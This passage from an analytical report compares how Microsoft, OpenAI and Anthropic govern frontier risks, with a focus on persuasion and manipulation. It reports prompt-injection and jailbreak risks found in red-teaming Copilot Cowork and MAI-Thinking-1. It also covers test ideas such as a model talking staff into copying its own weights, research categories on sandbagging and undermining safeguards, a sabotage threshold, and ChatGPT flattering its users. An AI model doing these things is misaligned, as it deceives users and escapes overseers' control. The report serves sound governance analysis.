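Microsoft's definition of harmful manipulation covers a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". It is broader than Google's in that it doesn't mention a threat actor, although Microsoft's framework as a whole concerns abilities that people could misuse. Unlike Microsoft, Google has set a threshold for harmful manipulation and published results.

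The screening makes this worse because persuasion is not among the six general abilities it covers. A model that was very good at changing people's minds but ordinary at mathematics and coding might not get a deeper assessment. Microsoft intends to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests as those tests improve.

For now, Microsoft relies more on rules for products and users to limit manipulation. It prohibits customers from using its generative AI to manipulate people, but this ban works only against those who intend to. It also observes that persuasion risks often come from a particular deployment, which puts responsibility for them back on product reviewers. According to the transparency report, the February changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, adding manipulation to the list changed what Microsoft discloses more than what its staff do.

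### Copilot Cowork and MAI-Thinking-1

One of the case studies Microsoft uses to illustrate its process is Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, such as sending emails and arranging meetings, inside a company's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft put it through a Sensitive Use review because it can take actions. Reviewers and the AI Red Team identified several risks: users might trick it into breaking its rules, text planted in a document or web page might hijack it, and it might produce harmful or inaccurate work.

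The developers wrote tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instruction. It can access only data that the user can already access. It also refuses to assess an individual employee's performance or profile people by protected characteristics. A test of the underlying model would probably have missed these harms to third parties. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

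The account includes no test scores, only a statement that the results showed more resistance to attack, and no information on whether reviewers delayed anything. Still, a reader can follow a hazard from its discovery to a specific change in the product.

The transparency report covers MAI-Thinking-1 in much less detail, giving it only one paragraph. Microsoft AI, the company's own model-building division, trained this general reasoning model from scratch. The paragraph lists harmful content, agentic risks and misuse for cyberattacks as the main concerns, then describes a private preview with selected customers and a public preview in August 2026. It does not say whether the model went through the leading-indicator screening, what rating it received or whether executives approved it, although the report ought to show the frontier branch being used in this case.

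*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report, describes fifteen rounds of internal red teaming with more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns of conversation. Testers kept finding the same patterns, such as harmful requests presented as fiction, and the developers used the findings to retrain the model. The share of successful attacks fell by about 22% across the most urgent categories. It fell by about 44% for general attempts to bypass the safeguards, but by only about 20% for mental health. The internal testing did not cover agents' use of tools, even though Microsoft AI promotes the model for agentic coding and the transparency report lists agentic risks among its main concerns.

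The technical report states that structured tests of dangerous capabilities, and of how much help the model gives people who want to do harm, were "out of scope for this release". The sentence appears in a passage on red teaming by the AI Red Team and outside firms, so another group at Microsoft may have run such tests, but none of these documents gives results. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has no frontier rating, and its entry for an acceptable-use policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft AI's launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), covers how the developers trained the model to be both safe and helpful but does not mention the frontier framework.

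Refusal tests can't replace capability tests. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 balanced safety and helpfulness better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, got past its safeguards 26.8% of the time, about the same rate as for Sonnet 4.6. How much that matters depends on what information the model could give a determined attacker once the safeguards had failed, which only a capability test can measure.

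There may be an innocent explanation for the silence. The framework requires screening for models that fall under frontier-model laws, and MAI-Thinking-1 might have been too small. It uses about 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, and the developers trained it on about 33.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is to multiply these two figures together and then by six:

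6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.36 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵. The estimate leaves out the later reinforcement learning, which could have used a lot of compute, so it doesn't show whether the model fell below the threshold. The framework also covers, more generally, Microsoft's "most advanced models", which might well include the division's leading reasoning model. Microsoft could resolve the question by stating in one sentence that the framework did not apply or that the model had passed the screening.

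### Models from other companies

Microsoft describes its frontier framework as integrated with its wider programme. That claim is weakest for models it did not build. Microsoft's applications may combine its own models with other companies', and its Foundry platform offers customers both. The wider programme covers all of these products. The frontier framework mostly covers Microsoft's own models, and it applies to another company's model only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it (trains the finished model further).

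"Substantially" means that the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing power as went into the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is nearly half of the estimate for training MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, so the rule applies only to enormous projects, not to ordinary customisation.

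Computing power is a convenient measure of effort, but it is a poor guide to danger because modest fine-tuning could teach a model a narrow, harmful skill or weaken its refusals. The framework seems to address this for models that have already had a deeper assessment. Staff must reassess them if someone gains the ability to fine-tune them, or if fine-tuning might affect a tracked ability. This requirement does not cover third-party models that never entered the process.

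This arrangement is reasonable in that the original developer knows the model best and may already have tested it for the same dangers, so a second full assessment could waste scarce expertise. But Microsoft may give the model tools, memory and access to company files that the developer never tested it with. The Sensitive Use review can cover the resulting product, as it did with Cowork, but the framework does not specify who must check whether those additions have invalidated the developer's frontier assessment.

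In practice, Microsoft can hold back another company's model. TechStory reports that Microsoft's security staff red-teamed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, throughout July 2025, while Microsoft held off offering it widely on its Azure cloud service. The concern began when the Grok chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X. If the report is right, a public scandal prompted the caution, and Microsoft did not need a capability threshold to act.

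### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft once ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with OpenAI, whose models it was putting into its products. As Microsoft described it in 2023, the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that met one would go to the board before its first release or its use in a further product. Microsoft dated the process to 2021, before any law required it, and said GPT-4 had gone through it.

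By several accounts, an early version of GPT-4 reached the public without the board's approval. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have used the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft did not at first disclose the test in India, according to Semafor. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that putting the early model into Bing could lead to "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway (summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*).

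The claim about the board came later. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book on OpenAI by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In Hagey's account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's own directors. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central repeats the India claim from the Journal, so it is not separate confirmation.

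In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports their finding that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the board. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft first denied the claim and later confirmed it. This account of Microsoft's response is second-hand, but the central claim is hard to dismiss because two investigations agree on it and Microsoft reportedly confirmed it.

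The joint board's weakness was that it reviewed a model only if one of the partners submitted it, and Microsoft evidently could run a test without doing so. The organisers may also have seen a trial in one country's search engine as an experiment rather than a release. OpenAI warned about the chatbot's behaviour, but there was no way to stop the test in response, and OpenAI's directors could do little because they didn't know about it.

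A test from 2022 is not a fair measure of Microsoft's present system, because the frontier framework did not exist then and Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. But the framework does not mention the joint board, and its rule on fine-tuning would not cover an unmodified OpenAI model in a search engine. Today, review of a similar test would depend on the ordinary programme, and on somebody treating the test as a launch and answering the routing questions.

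### Who decides, and what reaches them

Microsoft's documents are in some ways clearer than Google's about who is responsible for what. The Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Uses programme, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, reviews changes to practice under the frontier framework before Microsoft adopts them. The Responsible AI Council, made up of vice presidents from across the business, meets quarterly to oversee the whole programme. The same office and senior leaders therefore see some of the work in both branches, though quarterly meetings are too infrequent for the council to catch most launches.

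Microsoft is clear that a restricted use cannot go ahead and that its executive officers can reject a frontier model. It is less clear about who can block the hundreds of Sensitive Use cases that fall into neither category. Microsoft says that its staff provide oversight and guidance and that teams review results at release checkpoints, but it does not explain who has the final say when a reviewer wants to stop a launch and a product team disagrees.

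After release, many reports of problems go to the Microsoft Security Response Center. It received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 13% of cases as harm derived from AI and 28% as "not a vulnerability". The most frequent subjects were malicious use, weapons and attempts to take over a system with hidden commands, as one would expect from a channel that grew out of software security, where outsiders report flaws. A complaint that an AI companion makes its users lonelier while working as designed doesn't fit that pattern well. It would more likely reach the product teams, which must also collect and sort feedback from their own users.

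Microsoft does a good deal to share information between teams. It tracks dozens of risks, including security, privacy and psychosocial ones, in a central catalogue, and shared software lets product, governance and leadership teams see test results and incident data together. The frontier framework requires the makers of a model to pass its test results and known limits to the teams that build on it.

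It is less certain that information would pass in the other direction, from reviewers to frontier assessors. In the earlier case, reviewers find that a memory feature weakens a model's refusals. If the model has already had a deeper assessment, the framework calls for a new one after a material change to the model's risk profile, and the reviewers' finding might qualify as such a change. But the framework does not require them to report this to the frontier assessors, and if the model came from another company, Microsoft may have no frontier assessment of its own to reopen.

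## OpenAI's documents: a hazard moved out of the frontier framework and partly back

OpenAI counted persuasion among its frontier risks in 2023, before Google or Microsoft listed anything similar. It dropped the category in April 2025, then restored a version of it in May 2026 in a second framework, written to meet new laws. Because the hazard stayed much the same while its place in the company changed, OpenAI's documents are useful for seeing how that placement matters.

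### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, for instance by enabling someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route, for instance by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

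OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required staff to halt further development until it had. OpenAI studies five more abilities as research categories, without setting thresholds for them. They include acting alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

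A release decision depends on two reports. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur and how well each protection works. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests other conditions.

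The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, predicts that none of these bodies would succeed in opposing something leadership wanted. It gives no example of one trying, so the prediction is a guess about how OpenAI would behave, but the written rules on appointments and decisions do leave the advisers dependent on the person they advise.

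### A Critical model before a new version

The April 2025 version appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. In a 7 August post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which still links to the April 2025 framework.

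OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model got that far. Instead, it described new safeguards in blog posts. On 18 August, it promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewriting had begun.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. But some training and testing of Astra continued under tighter security. That was consistent with the instruction to halt only if the new controls count as the Critical safeguards, which the framework had left unspecified. OpenAI eventually specified those safeguards outside the framework, in a section of *Path to Astra*.

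### Usage rules, monitoring and enforcement

Much of OpenAI's safety work happens outside the Preparedness Framework. The Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the platform safety teams' usage policies limit what customers may do. When OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023, it presented the new framework as an addition to its existing safety work.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) covers both kinds of work. Deep research is an agent that searches the internet and writes reports. The card lists six specific areas of risk: hidden commands in web pages, disallowed content, privacy, the ability to run code, bias and false statements. It also includes a scorecard for the frontier categories, with a rule that OpenAI could deploy only models that scored Medium or lower after safeguards. The card gives no such rule for the six areas. Google's card for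 Gemini 3 Pro has a similar split.

After release, automated classifiers look for harmful requests and block some. Human reviewers take the harder cases, and OpenAI can ban the users and organisations responsible. As at Google, the frontier-risk case for releasing a model can depend partly on this enforcement. For example, the Safety Advisory Group might consider how quickly human monitors respond, or how many accounts a red team can open before anyone notices.

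This part of the company also attends to other harms to users. OpenAI's *Safety*, an index of its announcements, lists a community safety report from October 2026 and new protections for teenagers.

### Persuasion as a tracked category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories, and persuasion was one of them. OpenAI defined the levels by comparing a model with the human persuasion it could replace at almost no cost:

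- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- **High:** the influence of a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** enough influence to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

The document gives an example in which a new model scores High. OpenAI withholds the model, protects it from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation agencies, and adds safeguards. It releases the model only after tests show that the model is back at Medium and an outside auditor, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, confirms the result.

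The document also describes sample tests. In one, people have a long-running conversation with a digital "friend", either a model or a human, and researchers compare how far each shifts their political beliefs. Other tests measure whether a model can raise donations, write phishing emails that fool employees, or talk staff into copying the model's own weights to a new location. OpenAI labelled all of these tests as illustrations, so their inclusion doesn't show that anyone ran them. The digital friend is closer to the hypothetical voice companion than anything in the current framework, although the test measures political belief rather than loneliness.

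The sample scorecard for persuasion also included monitored misuse, such as the share of users using a model for political persuasion. This would have linked trust and safety work to frontier-risk review, because what enforcement staff saw in live products would have counted towards a frontier rating.

OpenAI did later score persuasion, and in February 2025 it rated deep research Medium, the highest rating at which it could release the model. OpenAI's paper on deep research at first suggested that work on persuasion had influenced whether the company would offer the model to outside developers. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that the wording was wrong and that the two matters were separate. None of these documents describes a persuasion score delaying a release.

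### Five criteria, applied to persuasion

The April 2025 version introduced five criteria, and OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all of them. OpenAI did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, but readers can work through them.

| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably passes. In 2023 OpenAI itself described paths through elections and the extraction of secrets |
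| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Doubtful. An experiment can show that a conversation changes opinions, but not that a campaign would change a country |
| Severe | A plausible scenario with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful. A manipulated election counts only if violence or economic damage on that scale follows |
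| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably passes. Propaganda is old, but tailored conversation with millions of people at almost no cost is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can prevent or repair | Mostly fails. Opinions usually shift slowly, and opponents have time to reply |

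OpenAI's stated reason for removing persuasion was mostly severity. It wrote that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that only the last criterion could technically exclude persuasion, but this gives too little weight to severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm measures deaths and money, not damage to democracy, so a model could swing an election without meeting it.

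Still, OpenAI had room for judgement. AI self-improvement does not injure anyone directly either, but OpenAI tracks it because very rapid progress could overwhelm the company's oversight and leave other dangers unchecked. OpenAI could make a similarly indirect argument for tracking persuasion, since people misled by a model may fail to deal with some other danger.

OpenAI also did not make persuasion a research category, a label it created for abilities that miss the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. If it had, persuasion would have been reviewed periodically and the results sent to the Safety Advisory Group. Two parts of the old category survive in the research categories. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker what the attacker needs), and undermining safeguards includes deception by the model. The 2023 framework had placed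 tests for both under persuasion. The 2025 framework mainly dropped a model's power to change what large numbers of people believe.

### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will now address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and points to OpenAI's support for state legislation on labelling the origin of AI content and its continuing research on how models affect users' emotional wellbeing.

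*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions from outside experts. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called downgrading persuasion a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk was hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack.

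Radsch is right that the definition of severe harm leaves out many people whom a chatbot could hurt badly. But this is a better argument for a strong product review than for including those harms in a framework about mass casualties. OpenAI says in the framework that its other safety work covers less severe harms.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems were getting closer to posing them. Deep research had scored one level below High on persuasion two months earlier. But it had the same score on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI kept tracking cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The scores alone therefore don't show that OpenAI dropped persuasion to avoid a bad result.

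Mowshowitz's main objection is that people can normally correct a harm that develops slowly, but may not want to if a model has persuaded them that nothing is wrong. A model at the old Critical level could even convince people that it was not very persuasive. This is a good reason to doubt that the harm would always be reversible, but a much weaker one for a model that argues about as well as a newspaper columnist. Mowshowitz accepts that other OpenAI teams and society should deal with persuasion at the Medium level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise highly critical, says that removing the category "seems right" and expresses more concern about manipulation and deception than about changing people's views.

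Ordinary persuasion probably does belong with product and enforcement teams, so the remaining disagreement is about who would notice if a model became far more persuasive than any person. The 2023 framework required the Preparedness team to test for that before release. The 2025 version does not require anyone to test for it, and misuse investigators would see the change only after someone had exploited it.

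Outside testing complicates the critics' case. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every persuasion request in the evaluation, even though Google had a manipulation threshold and had tested the model against it. A company evidently doesn't need a frontier category to train its models to refuse such requests, and having one does not ensure that they will.

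These results measure whether the models refuse, so they don't show how persuasive the models would be if someone got past the refusals. They also involve openly harmful requests. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered ChatGPT's users without any such request, and a companion app could also leave its users dependent on it without one.

### Manipulation returns in a second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with frontier AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks overlap but list different dangers.

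| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the most serious risks | Compliance with frontier AI laws |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
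| Main categories | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation |
| Coverage | Releases that could plausibly reach a new threshold, and some agents that OpenAI uses only internally | Externally deployed models that meet the legal definitions, and some internal uses |

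The second framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. These are close to what OpenAI called persuasion in 2023 and have little to do with harms such as an app making its users lonelier.

OpenAI brought manipulation back as a category, but without most of the structure it once had. It has not defined any tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but is still in the early stages of developing a method for manipulation. It says that many of the risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release. That was essentially its position in 2025, so the new laws seem to have changed what OpenAI must write about more than its views.

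There is a sensible case for monitoring, because an influence operation needs accounts, a target and a way to reach an audience. Tests of a model in isolation reveal little about any of these, while investigators can see suspicious accounts working together. But monitoring starts late by design, and it works best against people who are breaking a rule. Relying on it also leaves the framework's procedure incomplete. Staff are supposed to review each category's tiers when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but manipulation has no tiers. Microsoft's framework has the same problem.

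The two frameworks set very different thresholds for severe harm. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the Preparedness Framework's threshold for casualties is about 40 times the other framework's threshold for deaths. Its financial threshold is at least 200 times as high, if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network and 60 patients died, the deaths would exceed the other framework's threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

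Now suppose that 60 people in different cities kill themselves over a year, and that conversations with the same chatbot materially contributed to each death. The total is the same, but these deaths would not meet either standard as written, because the second framework's figures apply to a single incident. OpenAI writes that severe harm "includes" such incidents, so it could count other cases but does not have to. The much lower figure therefore covers many more disasters, but does not clearly cover the harms an ordinary chatbot is most likely to cause, which build up across separate conversations.

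### Who would act on manipulation now

Each of OpenAI's three tracked categories has a clear owner. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the team had been disbanded and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff lead the work by subject. The spokesperson named no leader for manipulation. The list may have been incomplete, but OpenAI's frameworks do not name one either, and the company's 2025 plan divided work on manipulation among model behaviour, usage rules and misuse investigations.

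OpenAI's trigger for a frontier review is broader than Google's in one respect. A significant new feature on an existing model can start a review if the earlier Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies because of it. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A memory feature that weakened the model's refusals to help with biological weapons would be a good candidate for review. No tracked category covers users' attachment to the model, so a feature that only increased attachment would not be a good candidate.

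Much also depends on which models OpenAI calls frontier models. Goldman and Kahn report that the company released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

The chief executive decides whether to block a release, and the board can reverse that decision. The Frontier Governance Framework says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it sets no such level for manipulation. It also makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU, without saying that this board approves launches. Enforcement staff can ban an account that runs a propaganda campaign, but the public documents do not say whether they can stop the release of a model that is unusually good at writing propaganda.

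OpenAI's documents describe how findings from products can reach frontier reviewers. Its incident plan accepts reports from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press, and staff assess each one's severity and notify the appropriate teams. For models covered by the EU's law, a serious incident can require a new risk assessment. Under the Preparedness Framework, evidence that safeguards are not working should lead to a review of whether they are sufficient. In the other direction, employees can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so a product reviewer who knew what to ask for could learn about a frontier finding. Neither framework requires frontier testers to pass on a finding about persuasion that they make while testing for something else.

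OpenAI's clearest handover rule applies inside its research environment. Until August 2026, its monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The two frameworks set no comparable deadline for responding to signs that a released product is manipulating its users.

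## Anthropic's documents: a scaling policy beside a safeguards team

Anthropic publishes the results of its weapons tests and political-bias tests together in the system card that accompanies each major model, but two separate arrangements produce them. The Responsible Scaling Policy governs catastrophic risks. A Safeguards team writes the usage rules, tests models against them and acts on violations, so it combines trust-and-safety work with some of what Microsoft would call responsible-AI review.

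### What the scaling policy covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds, which concern models that could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon;
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one;
- sabotage important work without anyone noticing, in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
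- do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or harmful manipulation. Anthropic assesses those under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet laws in California and the EU. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the framework's subjects as cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI also has one framework of its own design and another to meet legal requirements, and only the second covers manipulation.

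Anthropic's first scaling policy defined catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. The current one refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a particular case meets the definition.

### What changed in February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures when the full safeguards were not ready, as long as they reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, an Anthropic employee points out that the company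 could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

Version 3.0, the February rewrite, separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Its own plans now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses its models together and explains whether their benefits justify the danger. The stricter standard, which requires a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, is now a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting it alone.

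Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

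The argument about competitors is serious, but accepting it made the policy much weaker as a rule for blocking launches. A reader of version 2.2 could describe a test result that would oblige Anthropic to hold a model back, but under the current version the reader would also need to know what other companies were about to release. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and on 30 November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

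### Who approves the risk

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The officer, who is an employee, also approves decisions about individual models, checks major contracts, interprets unclear passages in the policy and receives reports of violations. This is a lot of authority for the person who also has to carry out the policy. Staff can take a complaint to another executive instead, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer.

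The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to help hold it to its public mission, normally hear about a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. They must approve it themselves if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. This improves on Google's framework, which allows much the same argument without naming who has to accept it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that outside evaluators with access like an employee's have begun work inside the company.

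Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only when a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and is redacted so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions for themselves. A model crosses the threshold if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

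In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that model to be below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But unless the Trust asks for a review, one is required only if a *model* crosses the threshold, so a finding about the company as a whole may not trigger a review.

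After the scaling policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. Anthropic may have missed larger lapses, but readers can still learn more from this report about how a policy works in practice than from most published procedures. The current policy calls for a third party to check compliance about once a year.

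### What the Safeguards team does

The Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, which reproduces Anthropic's description of the team, says they work at every stage of a model's life. They write the Usage Policy, which covers subjects such as child safety, elections, cybersecurity, healthcare and finance. They influence how Anthropic trains its models and test those models for harmful answers. After release they enforce the rules and look for new patterns of misuse.

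In October 2024, while planning its protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic explained how such monitoring could work. Classifiers would check requests and replies in real time and could block them. A slower system would then use a cheap model to scan large numbers of conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. People would decide the hard cases. When someone found a jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards), staff would patch it and retrain the classifiers.

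The scaling policy depends on this kind of work. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, so it justifies releasing them by arguing that its safeguards would stop the novice. The policy also sets targets for the work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

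This integration has practical consequences, but the target covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Because the policy is limited to catastrophic risks, it creates no similar pressure to work on users' wellbeing.

The link between frontier tests and safeguards also affects what customers can buy. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

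### Five kinds of harm

Anthropic has published a general framework for analyzing harms short of catastrophe. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* lists its five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy, which covers people's freedom to make their own decisions. According to Plushcap's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, staff also consider how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, how much the technology contributes to it and whether reducing it is feasible.

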